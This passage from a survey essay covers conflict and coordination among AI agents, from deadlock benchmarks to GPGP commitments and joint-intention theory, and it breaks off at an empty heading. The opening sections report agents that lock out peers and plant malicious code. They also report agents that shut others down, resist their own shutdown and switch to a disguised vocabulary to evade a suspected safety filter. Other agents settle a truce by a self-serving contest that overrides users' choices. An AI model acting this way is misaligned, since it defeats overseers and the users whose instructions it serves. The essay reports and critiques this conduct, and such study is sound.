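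The fights seem to begin with a misunderstanding. Suppose an agent installs its Rust version and later finds a Go version in its place. Its instructions don't mention any other agents, and it can't tell whether the change came from an attacker or from someone doing an assigned job. It assumes an attack and locks the other agent out. The Go agent now faces deliberate obstruction. Each defensive act gives the other side a reason to retaliate, so both agents' suspicions become correct.

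Fighting tended to stop once the agents explained their instructions to each other. They could then see that their instructions conflicted and that the others weren't simply hostile. In many of these episodes, they apologized in files or in notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

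A shared record of goals might therefore have prevented some of the fights, because the Rust agent could have read the Go agent's assignment before encountering its code. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since the agents always started unaware of each other. Models that explain themselves may also be more inclined to make peace for other reasons.

The experiment was also a deliberate stress test. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers chose contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrator rights. So the percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use. All the agents were also Claude models. But behavior Anthropic had seen in a real deployment inspired the design.

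At least one similar conflict started by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a faulty setup that sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents working on math problems in the same folder. The agents shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary. Nobody had given these agents contradictory instructions, and the conflict apparently arose just from shared resources and unexplained shutdowns.

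### Truces at the users' expense

After a truce, the three agents still had incompatible instructions for the same backend. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they settled the conflict by comparing how well the application performed in each language and keeping the version that performed best.

The contest was less neutral than it looked. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed an objective comparison after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measures that favored it. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up control of the code and the tasks their users had assigned.

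By Anthropic's definition this is a truce, and it is better than an endless fight. At least two users were bound to be disappointed anyway, because the backend could not be migrated to all three languages. But no user had agreed to choose the language by performance. Someone might want Go because the company's staff know it, even if Rust is faster. The agents that held a contest made that choice for the people it affected, instead of asking for a human to intervene as other agents did.

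*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that agents should not be able to rewrite the rules that protect their users' instructions. Someone outside the group of agents should decide whether a task is complete, and the system should stop and ask a human when instructions conflict. A coordinator with real authority could also have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began, but the chief executive in the game-building experiment had no such authority.

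Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in communication networks in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*. They use the term "hard contradiction" for demands that no plan can satisfy together. In their example, one instruction requires a mobile cell's data rate to stay below 5 megabits per second, while another requires more than 8. The system can refuse a request, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule. The three migration instructions contradict each other in the same way, and any of these remedies could have been used if someone had compared the instructions before the agents started.

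Other conflicts are harder to find by reading a list of goals. In an example from Janz and colleagues, one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage while another saves power in a way that undoes the improvement. The agents act on different equipment, and the problem appears only when both changes take effect. To catch it, engineers have to simulate the combined changes first or measure their effects afterwards.

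### Queues and deadlocks

Agents can also block each other when their tasks are compatible and none of them is hostile, because they need the same limited resource at the same time. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs.

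This resembles the compute game. An agent that asks more often probably improves its own chances whatever the others do, but if every agent does this, requests overwhelm the system. Knowing that other agents also have jobs to run doesn't remove the incentive.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practices, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. A limit on requests built into the system would not depend on that willingness. In the company's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents could talk to each other but still all adopted the same strategy and turned selfish at the same time. Agents' readiness to agree can also be a problem, as when sellers collude on prices.

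A deadlock can happen even when all the agents share a goal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested this in *DPBench* with five agents at the dining philosophers' table, each needing two shared forks to eat. At each step, all five choose at the same time whether to pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, release what they hold or wait. Their instructions are to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals and share the meals fairly.

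The agents deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13%. The random agents probably did better because they rarely all made the same move, while copies of one model tend to reach for the same side. With 20 or 30 runs per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and the random agents could be due to chance.

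The measure is also strict, because a run counts as a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. Runs in which some agents haven't eaten enough after 30 steps also count as deadlocks.

The researchers then changed the setup for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Change to the setup | Runs with a deadlock |
|---|---|
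| No stated goal | 100% |
| None (stated group goal, no messages) | 90% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Ten agents at the table | 10% |
| Advice to predict what neighbors will do | 5% |
| Five rounds of messages before each action | 5% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% |
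| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% |

Telling the agents how to avoid blocking each other solved the problem, while stating the group's goal made little or no difference. The fixed-order rule had even-numbered agents pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents pick up the left. Even the advice to predict neighbors' actions included a partial rule, telling agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once.

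The results for messages qualify those from the library game, where A spoke first and B could adapt. With a single round of messages, all five philosophers announce their plans at once, so they can all announce the same move and have no chance to revise it. After three rounds, they had usually worked out different moves, although they did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

Ten agents may have done better than five mainly because all ten are less likely to hold exactly one fork at the same moment. This doesn't mean that larger teams generally coordinate better.

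The fixed order produced more meals than three rounds of discussion (0.73 per step, compared with 0.56) and required no extra calls to the model, while discussion required four to five times as many calls. But the fixed order distributed the meals less evenly, with a fairness score of 0.41 compared with 0.69 for discussion, where 1 means that everyone eats equally often. That may not matter if all the agents work for one user, but if they work for different users, some users would have a reason to object to the fixed order.

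## What would explicit and negotiable dependencies look like?

A fixed order for picking up forks works because the philosophers face the same problem at every step. In a software project, dependencies differ from task to task and change during the work, so agents need a way to record and revise them. The most developed method dates from the early 1990s and has two parts. TAEMS (Task Analysis, Environment Modeling, and Simulation) is a notation for tasks and the relations between them. Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP) is a set of procedures that agents use to make, and sometimes break, promises about those tasks. Decker and Lesser described five of these procedures, and Decker tested them in simulations for a doctoral thesis, *Environment Centered Analysis and Design of Coordination Mechanisms* (1995).

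### Tasks and relations in TAEMS

The largest unit in TAEMS is a task group, which contains all the tasks that affect each other. Tasks divide into smaller tasks and finally into methods, which are the actions an agent can schedule. In the online shop, the task group would be to display prices correctly, one task would be to store prices in cents, and one method for that task would be to convert the `total` column. Another method might be to add a second column for cents and leave `total` unchanged.

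Every method takes time and produces some quality, a number that measures how well it went. If a task needs all of its parts, its quality is that of the worst part. If any one part is enough, its quality is that of the best. Each task group also has a deadline, after which further quality doesn't count. Together, the agents try to maximize

$$U(E)=\sum_{T\in E} Q(T, D(T))$$

where $E$ is the set of task groups, $D(T)$ is the deadline of task group $T$, and $Q(T,t)$ is its quality at time $t$. Since only the sum matters, the agents can skip one task, or do it badly, in order to do another one well.

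*Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework* (Lesser, Decker and colleagues, 2004) divides the relations between tasks into hard and soft ones. A hard relation determines whether a task can succeed at all. If A's schema change *enables* B's interface, the interface can't have any quality until the schema change is complete.

A soft relation affects only how fast or how well a task is done. One task *facilitates* another if finishing it first makes the other faster or better. For example, if A writes a short note about the new schema, C doesn't have to work it out from the code. One task *hinders* another if it makes the other slower or worse, as when A fills the test database with half-converted prices that C then has to clean up. Both relations include numbers for the size of the effect, so an agent can judge whether a dependency is worth any effort.

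Each agent starts with a partial view that contains its own tasks, so agent A may not know that B's interface exists. To find how its tasks relate to other agents' tasks, A needs a domain-specific check, which GPGP leaves to the programmer. In a network of sensors that track vehicles, the check can look for agents whose areas overlap. For the shop, someone would have to write a check that detects that B's code reads `total`.

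TAEMS also leaves out most of the content of the work. It can record that B needs A's schema and by when, but it has no natural way to record that `total` is now in cents. B would at least wait for the new schema before writing the interface, and might notice the change then. The interface declarations in *AECP* cover content better than TAEMS does, but timing less well.

### Commitments and the five mechanisms

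GPGP agents coordinate by making commitments to each other. A "do" commitment promises a certain quality on a task, and a "deadline" commitment promises it by a certain time:

- $C(\mathit{Do}(T,q))$ is fulfilled at time $t$ when $Q(T,t)\geq q$.
- $C(\mathit{DL}(T,q,t_{dl}))$ is fulfilled at time $t$ when $Q(T,t)\geq q$ and $t\leq t_{dl}$.

Here $q$ is the lowest acceptable quality and $t_{dl}$ is the deadline. An agent that sends another agent a commitment also promises to send it the result. Each agent's scheduler chooses methods and start times based on the agent's view of the tasks, its own commitments and those it has received. If A promises the schema by hour 4, B's scheduler won't start the interface before then.

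Five mechanisms produce the information and commitments that the schedulers use. Designers can combine them freely:

1. Sharing views. An agent tells others about its private tasks. It can share all of them, none of them, or only those related to something the others already know about.
2. Sending results. An agent sends only the results it has promised, or also the final results of each task group, or everything.
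3. Avoiding duplicates. When several agents plan to do the same thing, each announces a commitment and waits for the others' announcements. They all apply the same tie-breaking rule, so they agree on who keeps the job without sending another message.
4. Handling hard relations. An agent whose task enables someone else's promises to finish it as early as its schedule allows.
5. Handling soft relations. An agent does the same for a task that facilitates someone else's. Decker and Lesser did not include a mechanism for tasks that hinder others.

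The third mechanism solves, with little overhead, a problem that language-model agents still have. Many agents in Anthropic's game-building experiment created the same branch, and a shared tie-breaking rule would have left only one of them with the job.

Later versions of GPGP added a "don't" commitment, a promise not to run a task during a certain period. Lesser and colleagues use it for resources that only one agent can use at a time. Agents bid for a time slot, and the others commit to not using the resource during the winner's slot.

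### When to break a commitment

A GPGP agent may break a commitment if this improves the overall result. Its scheduler proposes the most valuable schedule it can find and the best schedule that honors the agent's commitments. If these differ, the agent compares how each would change the value of the task groups it has made commitments about. These values can include information from other agents, because a task that looks unimportant to one agent may matter a great deal to another.

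Each commitment also has a negotiability index of high, medium or low, which indicates how hard it would be to reschedule if the agent broke the commitment. Negotiability is low for commitments based on hard relations, since the other agent can't proceed without the result, and high for those based on soft relations. When several agents could do a job, one agent's promise to do it starts with high negotiability, which drops to medium once the others leave the job to that agent, because they now rely on it.

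An agent uses the index only to choose between equally valuable schedules, and prefers the more negotiable one. If the schedules are still tied, the agent takes the shorter one, and if they are also the same length, it chooses at random.

When an agent breaks a commitment, it makes the best replacement commitment it can, such as one with a later deadline or lower quality, and informs the affected agents. They may then have to change their own schedules and break commitments to others. Decker and Lesser report that such chain reactions generally stay under control, partly because agents break less important commitments first and partly because schedulers can often find another way to do the work.

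The original GPGP is therefore explicit but only partly negotiable. The other agents learn about a change, but have no procedure for contesting it. Lesser and colleagues call the original mechanisms basically single-shot, with no search among agents for a commitment that suits both sides. In their example, agent A has promised to help B by time 5, then meets agent C, who would benefit more. A can't help both before their deadlines, so it breaks its promise to B and makes one to C. This is the right choice if the estimates are right, but only A knows about all three agents' tasks, so neither B nor C could point out a mistake in the comparison.

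### The schema change with numbers

Suppose A's schema change takes 4 hours, and B needs the new schema to build its interface, which takes another 3. The interface is due at hour 8 and is worth 10 points. If A starts right away and promises the schema by hour 4, B finishes at hour 7.

Now A discovers a fault that it could repair in 2 hours. The repair is worth 6 points, but only if A does it immediately. The repair would delay the schema to hour 6 and B's interface to hour 9, an hour after the deadline. The team would gain 6 points and lose 10, so A should keep its commitment.

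But suppose B could also build a simpler interface in 2 hours, worth 7 points. With the schema at hour 6, B could finish this version exactly on time. The delay would then lose 3 points but gain 6, so the agents should renegotiate.

| What the agents do | Schema ready | B finishes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its commitment | Hour 4 | Hour 7 | 10 |
| A does the repair, B builds the full interface | Hour 6 | Hour 9 (too late) | 6 |
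| A does the repair, B builds the simple interface | Hour 6 | Hour 8 | 13 |

Neither agent can find the best plan alone, because only A knows about the repair and only B knows about the simple interface. If A knows only that B's interface is worth 10 points, it will keep its commitment and the team will miss out on 3 points. If A doesn't know even that, it may do the repair and leave B with nothing. A record showing only that the interface depends on the schema would not be enough to choose the best plan, because the choice depends on how much B loses from a delay.

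Lesser and colleagues propose attaching a marginal gain and a marginal loss to each commitment. The marginal gain is how much better off the receiving agent is with the commitment than without it, and the marginal loss is how much worse off the promising agent is. A commitment is worth keeping as long as the gain exceeds the loss. Agents can also make counter-offers. For example, if one agent asks for a result with quality 8 by time 10, the other might reply that it can deliver quality 6 by then or quality 12 by time 15. The first agent then chooses the option it believes is better for both. In their experiments, additional rounds of offers were worthwhile for problems of medium difficulty, but not for very easy or very hard ones.

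They also recommend including the chance of failure. If an agent's task depends on an earlier task that succeeds 70% of the time, and its own task then succeeds 80% of the time, the agent can deliver in only 56% of cases. The other agent should know this and when it will find out whether the earlier task worked, so that it can prepare an alternative.

The calculation assumes that a point for A is worth as much as a point for B, which is reasonable if they have the same owner. If they work for different users, A's gain of 6 does not help the user who gets the simpler interface. The original GPGP had no penalty for breaking a commitment, and it gave agents no guarantee that others would do their part of a shared goal. Theories of joint commitment try to provide that guarantee.

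### When coordination paid off in simulations

In Decker's tests on 300 randomly generated sets of tasks, GPGP agents with all five mechanisms produced 1.14 times the quality of agents that only broadcast their results. They did better in 21% of cases, worse in 8% and equally well in the rest. The larger difference was in effort, since the coordinated agents avoided a lot of duplicate work. Decker deliberately chose conditions that were easy for the uncoordinated agents, with few hard relations and little time pressure, so the benefit may be larger in other settings.

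On the same tasks, the GPGP agents achieved 85% of the quality of a central scheduler. The central scheduler was given a complete view of every task, which a real coordinator would rarely have, and needed much more computing time. In a later application with teams that service aircraft, Lesser and colleagues report that agents using this approach always reached at least 98% of the best possible result, in about a tenth of the time a central scheduler took. They could make this comparison only for problems of moderate size.

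Sharing more information was not always worthwhile. In one experiment, Decker gave identical tasks to four agents that coordinated over soft relations and four that did not. When a facilitating task shortened another by less than about 10%, the coordinating agents did worse, even though messages were free. They lost time by delaying tasks and rearranging their schedules to wait for help that made little difference. Decker summarizes the trade-off as

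$$\text{expected benefit} = P\,(B - C) - C_{\text{detect}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the relation exists, $B$ is the benefit of using it, $C$ is the cost of communicating and rescheduling, and $C_{\text{detect}}$ is the cost of looking for it. The benefit grew when the agents had more work than they could complete properly.

In another experiment, teams of five agents made commitments either with or without sharing views of their related tasks. Teams that shared views sent an average of 7 more messages and did 20 fewer units of work, probably because they avoided duplication. But the teams didn't differ significantly in the quality of their results or in how soon they finished. Whether sharing views is an improvement depends on whether the extra messages use more resources than the avoided work would have.

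Agents did worst when they shared views without making commitments. Decker explains that these agents saw others could do a task, held back, and waited until the deadline for results that nobody had promised to send. They finished much later than average and produced lower-quality work. A shared list of tasks can have the same effect if it doesn't show who has agreed to do what.

All these results come from simulations in which agents followed the rules exactly. Decker and Lesser assume that agents don't intentionally lie and that agents believe what others tell them, but the coding agents in *CooperBench* often gave false reports or ignored accurate ones. GPGP also needs estimates of durations and values, which a language-model agent would have to guess.

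### Finding conflicts in advance

TAEMS can describe how two known tasks affect each other, but agents should ideally discover a conflict before choosing how to do the tasks. One way is to summarize each goal by listing the preconditions and effects of all the plans that could achieve it. Two agents can then compare their summaries instead of every detail of their plans.

Suppose B's current interface needs `total` to be in euros. A can convert the column or add a second one. The summary of A's goal lists changing the unit of `total` as a possible effect, and the summary of B's goal lists `total` being in euros as a condition. Comparing the summaries reveals a possible conflict, which the agents can avoid if A agrees to add a column. If every plan for A's goal changed the unit, the conflict would be certain, and the agents would have to reorder their work or change one of the goals.

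*Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) develops this method for several agents whose plans run at the same time. The agents first look for conflicts in the most general descriptions of their plans. They go into more detail only where they need to, and resolve conflicts by ruling out some options or fixing the order of some steps. Each agent can still fill in the rest of its plan as it likes, so A could choose the new column's name without asking B.

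According to Clement and colleagues, the summary contains every condition and effect that might matter, so agents can't overlook a relevant condition. This is true only of plans whose conditions and effects someone has written out. The summary also doesn't show which choice leads to which effect, or exactly when, so agents may have to check the details to find out whether a possible conflict is real. Although summaries are usually much shorter than the full plans, they can become very large when an agent has many goals and many ways of achieving them.

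The same idea works for a single agent with several goals. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, used summaries to keep one goal from interfering with another. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) describes how to extract such summaries automatically from an agent's plan library. It reports earlier findings that even weak summaries make planning considerably faster.

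Language-model agents usually have no library of plans. They make a plan when they receive the task and may change it halfway through. A model could write a summary of what its plan needs and changes, but nothing would guarantee that the summary was complete. For instance, the agent that added the price cache might have left out the rule its patch created.

### Do sub-goals carry a reason to cooperate?

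No list of dependencies will be complete, so it would help if agents had a general reason not to obstruct each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that sub-goals give them one. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal, such as a sub-goal in a goal structure, because it serves another goal.

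Their first example is someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. The baker doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa, there will be no cake. Getting cocoa therefore comes with an unstated condition that it must not ruin the other steps. The baker needs no extra rule or kindness to respect this condition, because it follows from the purpose of getting the cocoa.

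In their second example, several chefs work for the long-term success of a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for one customer has reason to avoid wasting ingredients that others may need, and to be predictable, for instance by putting the eggs back where the others will look for them. Nobody knows what the next customers will order, so it makes sense to protect things that are useful for many dishes, such as clean plates and counter space.

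In the shop example, the argument implies that a record should state each task's purpose. An agent told only to store prices in cents is finished once it has converted the column. If it also knows that the purpose is to show customers what they paid, it has a reason to find out what else reads the column. The agent still has to realize that something else might read it, and be able to check.

Wentworth and Lorell go further and suggest building AI systems that have only instrumental goals. They reason that if many different goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that protects these resources will rarely get in anyone's way, whatever their goals are. Such systems might be corrigible, meaning roughly that they would let people correct them or shut them down.

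One of several objections from readers of the post was that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Agents that know they share an aim will want to make their actions clear to each other anyway, so the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals may add little. An agent with a different aim, however, might leave no resources for the others.

A reply defending the post proposed treating each sub-goal as a problem with constraints that protect other sub-goals. If many different goals led to similar constraints, an agent could respect those constraints without knowing everyone's ultimate goals. The objector found this clearer but doubted it would work in practice, because constraints tend to be either easy to get around or too strict for the agent to do anything. An agent needs someone to ask when it is unsure whether it has gone too far.

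Another reader gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. The other chefs can't cook while it is closed, but the restaurant may do better in the long run. Serving the larger goal can require obstructing a sub-goal, just as A should delay B's interface when the repair does more good than the delay does harm. A rule against ever making another agent's task harder would forbid both the renovation and the repair.

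Other readers noted that the argument fails for opponents, who have reason to obstruct each other, and for an agent powerful enough not to need anyone's cooperation. Similarly, an agent's concern for a shared environment may do little for others who live in it.

The objections are much stronger against the proposal for AI systems without terminal goals than against the modest claim about sub-goals. The cake argument seems right about what agents that share a goal have reason to do. But the post doesn't test whether language models act on such reasons when a prompt states the larger goal, and stating it did little to help in the dining philosophers problem.

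One suggestion in the discussion resembles GPGP. A planner could put a price on everything its sub-goals compete for, including side effects such as noise, and let each sub-goal use what is worth the price. An agent could then obstruct another when the benefit exceeds the price. In the schema example, the price of a two-hour delay is 10 points if B has only the full interface and 3 if it also has the simple one.

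### What recent designs keep and drop

Task graphs have become common in software for language-model agents. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs that divide a goal into sub-goals and connect them with arrows showing order, data or logical relations. A program can then identify which tasks are ready and start them in parallel.

Some designs use the graph to assign tasks before work begins. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between time spent working and time spent on dependencies between agents. Giving each agent a larger group of related tasks reduces these dependencies, but fewer tasks can run at once. In the shop, a single agent could do both the schema and the interface, so no negotiation would be needed.

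Other designs keep a shared graph for agents to use during the work. OpenIntent's *RFC-0002* (2026) specifies a format for "intents", which are goals with a status such as active, blocked or completed. Each intent can have a parent, the larger goal it belongs to, and a list of other intents it depends on. In its example, the parent goal is to resolve an outage. Deployment has to wait until the diagnosis and the fix are complete, while another agent can inform customers right away. An intent is blocked until all its dependencies are complete, and the server rejects circular dependencies.

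*Joint Task Graph Generation for Optimizing Multi-Agent Workloads* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) describes a joint planning phase in which agents take turns adding tasks and prerequisites to a single graph. The system merges duplicate tasks and orders the tasks so that each comes after its prerequisites. The merging resembles GPGP's mechanism for avoiding duplicates, but it happens before the agents start working.

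*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes LATTE (Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution), which lets the task graph grow during the work. Each team has a lead and several workers. A worker can claim a task that is ready, mark its task as complete, or propose a new task it discovers. The lead accepts or rejects these proposals, and can also take a task away from a stalled worker or order a check of a doubtful result.

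| | GPGP | OpenIntent | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard relations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soft relations | Yes | No | No |
| Values and deadlines for tasks | Yes | No | No |
| How the plan changes | Agents revise their own commitments and inform others | Programs add or remove tasks and dependencies | Workers propose new tasks and the lead decides |
| Evidence | Simulations with random tasks | None in the specification | 300 trials, including comparison teams |

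The newer designs keep task ordering, the part of TAEMS that is easiest to fill in. A language model can plausibly identify that one task must come before another, but it may be unable to estimate the loss from a two-hour delay. Without values or deadlines, the agents in the schema example can't tell whether A should do the repair first. The graph would show that B is waiting for A, but it would look the same whether the delay lost 3 points or 10.

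The designs also differ in how much of the graph agents can see. A LATTE worker receives a description of its own task and of the tasks directly before it. B would learn about A's schema change, but A would not learn that B's interface depends on the schema, which A needs to know before changing the unit. The lead sees the whole graph and could warn A. Mieczkowski and colleagues have a good reason to limit what workers see, since irrelevant information could confuse them, but it means the graph is only partly shared.

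LATTE has no operation for removing a dependency from the graph, though the lead can declare a task complete to let others proceed. OpenIntent's format lets programs delete dependencies, but its specification has no rule about who has to agree, so an agent might delete a dependency just because it is blocked by it. Neither design lets B formally ask A to keep the old column for another week and get an answer under known rules.

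A specification such as *RFC-0002*, whose status is "Proposed", defines what a system must do to comply. Readers can check whether its rules are clear and consistent, but not whether agents will enter the right dependencies, keep them up to date or act on them. Hartmann and Carbune's claim that their method may reduce idle time is a plausible prediction, not a measurement. LATTE has better support. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared it with other kinds of team, including one whose graph stayed fixed after planning, and found that LATTE's agents overwrote each other's work less often than agents without a graph.

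## What must agents commit to for a shared plan to work?

A task graph can show that agent B is waiting for agent A's schema, but it doesn't oblige A to tell B if the schema turns out to be impossible. In the 1990s, several computer scientists tried to define what team members must do for each other besides share a plan. Their definitions specify when an agent must inform the others, so programmers can build that duty into software.

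### Traffic and convoys

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but nobody would call them a team. Drivers who decide to travel together in a convoy seem to act more like a single agent with goals of its own.

A convoy needs more than drivers who each intend to do their part and know this about each other. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains why. Suppose one driver leads and another follows until he recognizes the way home. If the leader realizes that she doesn't know where he lives, she can no longer intend to lead him there, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off without telling him. Once the follower recognizes the way, he has what he wanted and may pull over to enjoy the scenery.

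The convoy can fall apart even if neither of these things happens and both drivers are considerate. When the leader makes an unexpected turn, the follower may conclude that she is lost and make other plans. If he stops because of engine trouble, she may conclude that he knows the way and drive on. Even if she would be willing to stop, he may be afraid to pull over because he doesn't know that. Each driver has to guess what the other's behavior means, because either could have learned something and not shared it.

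### Joint persistent goals

The members of a team don't all learn things at the same moment. The first member to discover that a goal is impossible has to give it up while the others are still working on it. Levesque and colleagues therefore rejected the simple solution of treating the team as one agent that keeps its goal until the team believes it has achieved the goal or never can. They added a weaker kind of goal that applies from the first member's discovery until the others find out.

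The result is a joint persistent goal, written $JPG(\Theta,p,q)$, where $\Theta$ is the team, $p$ is what the team wants to achieve and $q$ is its reason for wanting it. The definition relies on mutual belief: all members believe something, all believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), gives three conditions for a team of any size:

1. The members mutually believe that $p$ is currently false.
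2. They mutually believe that they all want $p$ to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because $q$ is false), they mutually believe that each of them holds $p$ as a weak goal.

An agent holds $p$ as a weak goal in either of two cases. In the ordinary case, it believes that $p$ is still false and wants to make it true. In the other, it has privately discovered that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and is committed to making this mutually believed.

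In the online shop, $p$ could be that the website reads its prices from the new schema, and $q$ that the owner wants prices in cents. Suppose the owner tells agent A to forget about cents. A then believes that $q$ is false, so it stops converting the column. But the team doesn't yet mutually believe this, so the third condition still requires A to hold $p$ as a weak goal. Since A is no longer pursuing $p$ itself, it must be committed to telling B and C until the whole team mutually believes that the goal is irrelevant. A would have the same duty if it found that the schema change was impossible or that someone had already made it.

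The duty to inform others therefore follows from the definition, as Levesque and colleagues prove for goals that turn out to be achieved or impossible. They also prove that a joint commitment gives each member an individual commitment to the goal. An agent can't abandon the goal merely because it suspects that a partner has done so, or that a partner suspects the agent of doing so. This may waste some effort, but the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first suspicion, and the agent can rely on its partners to tell it if the work becomes pointless.

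A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that the team is doing it. This explains why people working together say "ready" before they start and "uh-huh" along the way, and why someone who has finished their part may redo it if a partner ran into trouble.

But a joint persistent goal doesn't require agents to tell each other everything that matters. A's change to the unit of `total` neither achieves the team's goal nor makes it impossible or irrelevant. A could fulfill its duty to report on the goal by announcing that the schema was finished, without mentioning the unit. To prevent the shop's failure, A also needs a reason to consider what B needs.

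### Intending that a partner succeeds

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents SharedPlans, a theory of what agents must commit to when they plan together. In its main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate *intends to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She also *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. She doesn't have to plan his cooking, but she can't knowingly do things that conflict with it, and she has to consider helping.

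If Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan and Dan needs it for the lasagna, Kate can't plan an appetizer of spinach squares that also requires the pan, so she might make mushroom puffs. A general intention that dinner get made would not be enough to stop her from taking the pan, because she might believe Dan could make spaghetti instead. If Dan has to collect a child from day care and might not finish the lasagna, Kate considers collecting the child herself. Under the theory, an agent considers helping a partner when this saves it enough on the whole joint activity to be worth the effort.

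Similarly, if agent A intends that B be able to build the interface and believes that B needs to know the unit, A has a reason to tell B. Tambe points out that the agent must then work out which facts its partners need for their next steps. A joint persistent goal requires less reasoning because it directly commits the agent to reporting when the goal ends.

A group has a full SharedPlan when it has settled every part of the activity. The members mutually believe in one recipe, meaning a set of steps and the constraints on them, and they all intend that the group succeed. For every step, a person or subgroup has a complete plan for doing it. The other members believe that this person or subgroup has such a plan and can carry it out, and they intend that the person or subgroup succeed. They don't need to know the details of that plan, so it's possible that nobody knows the whole SharedPlan.

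Most real plans are partial. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having a recipe, as long as she knows a way to find one, such as calling her mother. For a group, Grosz and Kraus require either a full SharedPlan or a partial one together with a full plan for completing it. To complete a plan, the group agrees on a recipe and chooses someone able to do each step. An agent first treats a new step as a potential intention and checks whether it conflicts with its existing intentions. It then adopts the step or drops it. If a step later proves impossible, the plan becomes partial again and the group has to revise it. The theory leaves the procedures for negotiation and agreement to the agents' designers.

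Partners can still overlook conflicts because they don't know each other's recipes. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna contains mushrooms, she may use them all for her appetizer. To rule out such conflicts, agents would have to consider every way their partners might do their tasks or continually exchange full details. Grosz and Kraus think both are impractical, and suggest that recipes in some domains may need to list the resources that agents could compete for.

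Grosz and Kraus distinguish a SharedPlan from a contract. If Kate pays a mechanic to change her car's oil, she intends for the mechanic to succeed, but the mechanic is not committed to the rest of her plans. When a main program gives a helper a narrow task without explaining its purpose, the arrangement is closer to a contract than to a SharedPlan.

### Commitments and conventions

Agents also need rules for reconsidering their commitments. Jennings argues in *Commitments and conventions* (1993) that all coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, and a convention is a rule about when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. Jennings criticizes joint persistent goals for building one convention into the definition of commitment, which prevents a designer from changing the convention separately.

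One of Jennings's sample conventions is for agents with limited bandwidth. Under it, an agent drops a commitment when it has fulfilled it, can't fulfill it or no longer has a reason to. If the agent has fulfilled the commitment, it informs every agent with a related commitment. If it gives up, it always informs the agents that can't proceed without the result, but it informs agents that would just benefit from the result only if the network isn't overloaded. If A gave up on the schema, it would tell B, whose interface requires it. If C just wanted the schema to save time, A would tell C only if the network had capacity to spare.

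Agents that reconsider their plans too often spend their time deliberating, while agents that never reconsider may continue with useless work. Jennings cites 1991 experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, in which agents that never reconsidered did better than those that reconsidered readily. But Jennings adds that a more sophisticated convention for when to reconsider becomes considerably more useful when the environment changes quickly.

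Jennings's own model, joint responsibility, requires agents to commit to an agreed plan as well as to the goal. If the plan fails, they drop the plan but keep the goal. They first try to make a new plan with the same team, then with a different team, and give up the goal only if neither works. Objecting to a plan is therefore separate from giving up the goal. In the shop example, B could tell A that it would prefer a second column to replacing the `total` column, while remaining committed to displaying correct prices.

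The GRATE\* system used joint responsibility to manage the transport of electricity. From Tambe's description, it seems to have been designed for teams of three agents. One of them, the organizer, noticed when joint action was needed, put together a team and obtained the others' commitments. Jennings reports that, in tests, joint responsibility led to a high degree of coordination even in the most unpredictable situations, and that conventions were crucial to this. But Jennings gives no figures, so it's hard to judge how large the benefit was.

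### Helicopter teams without explicit team goals

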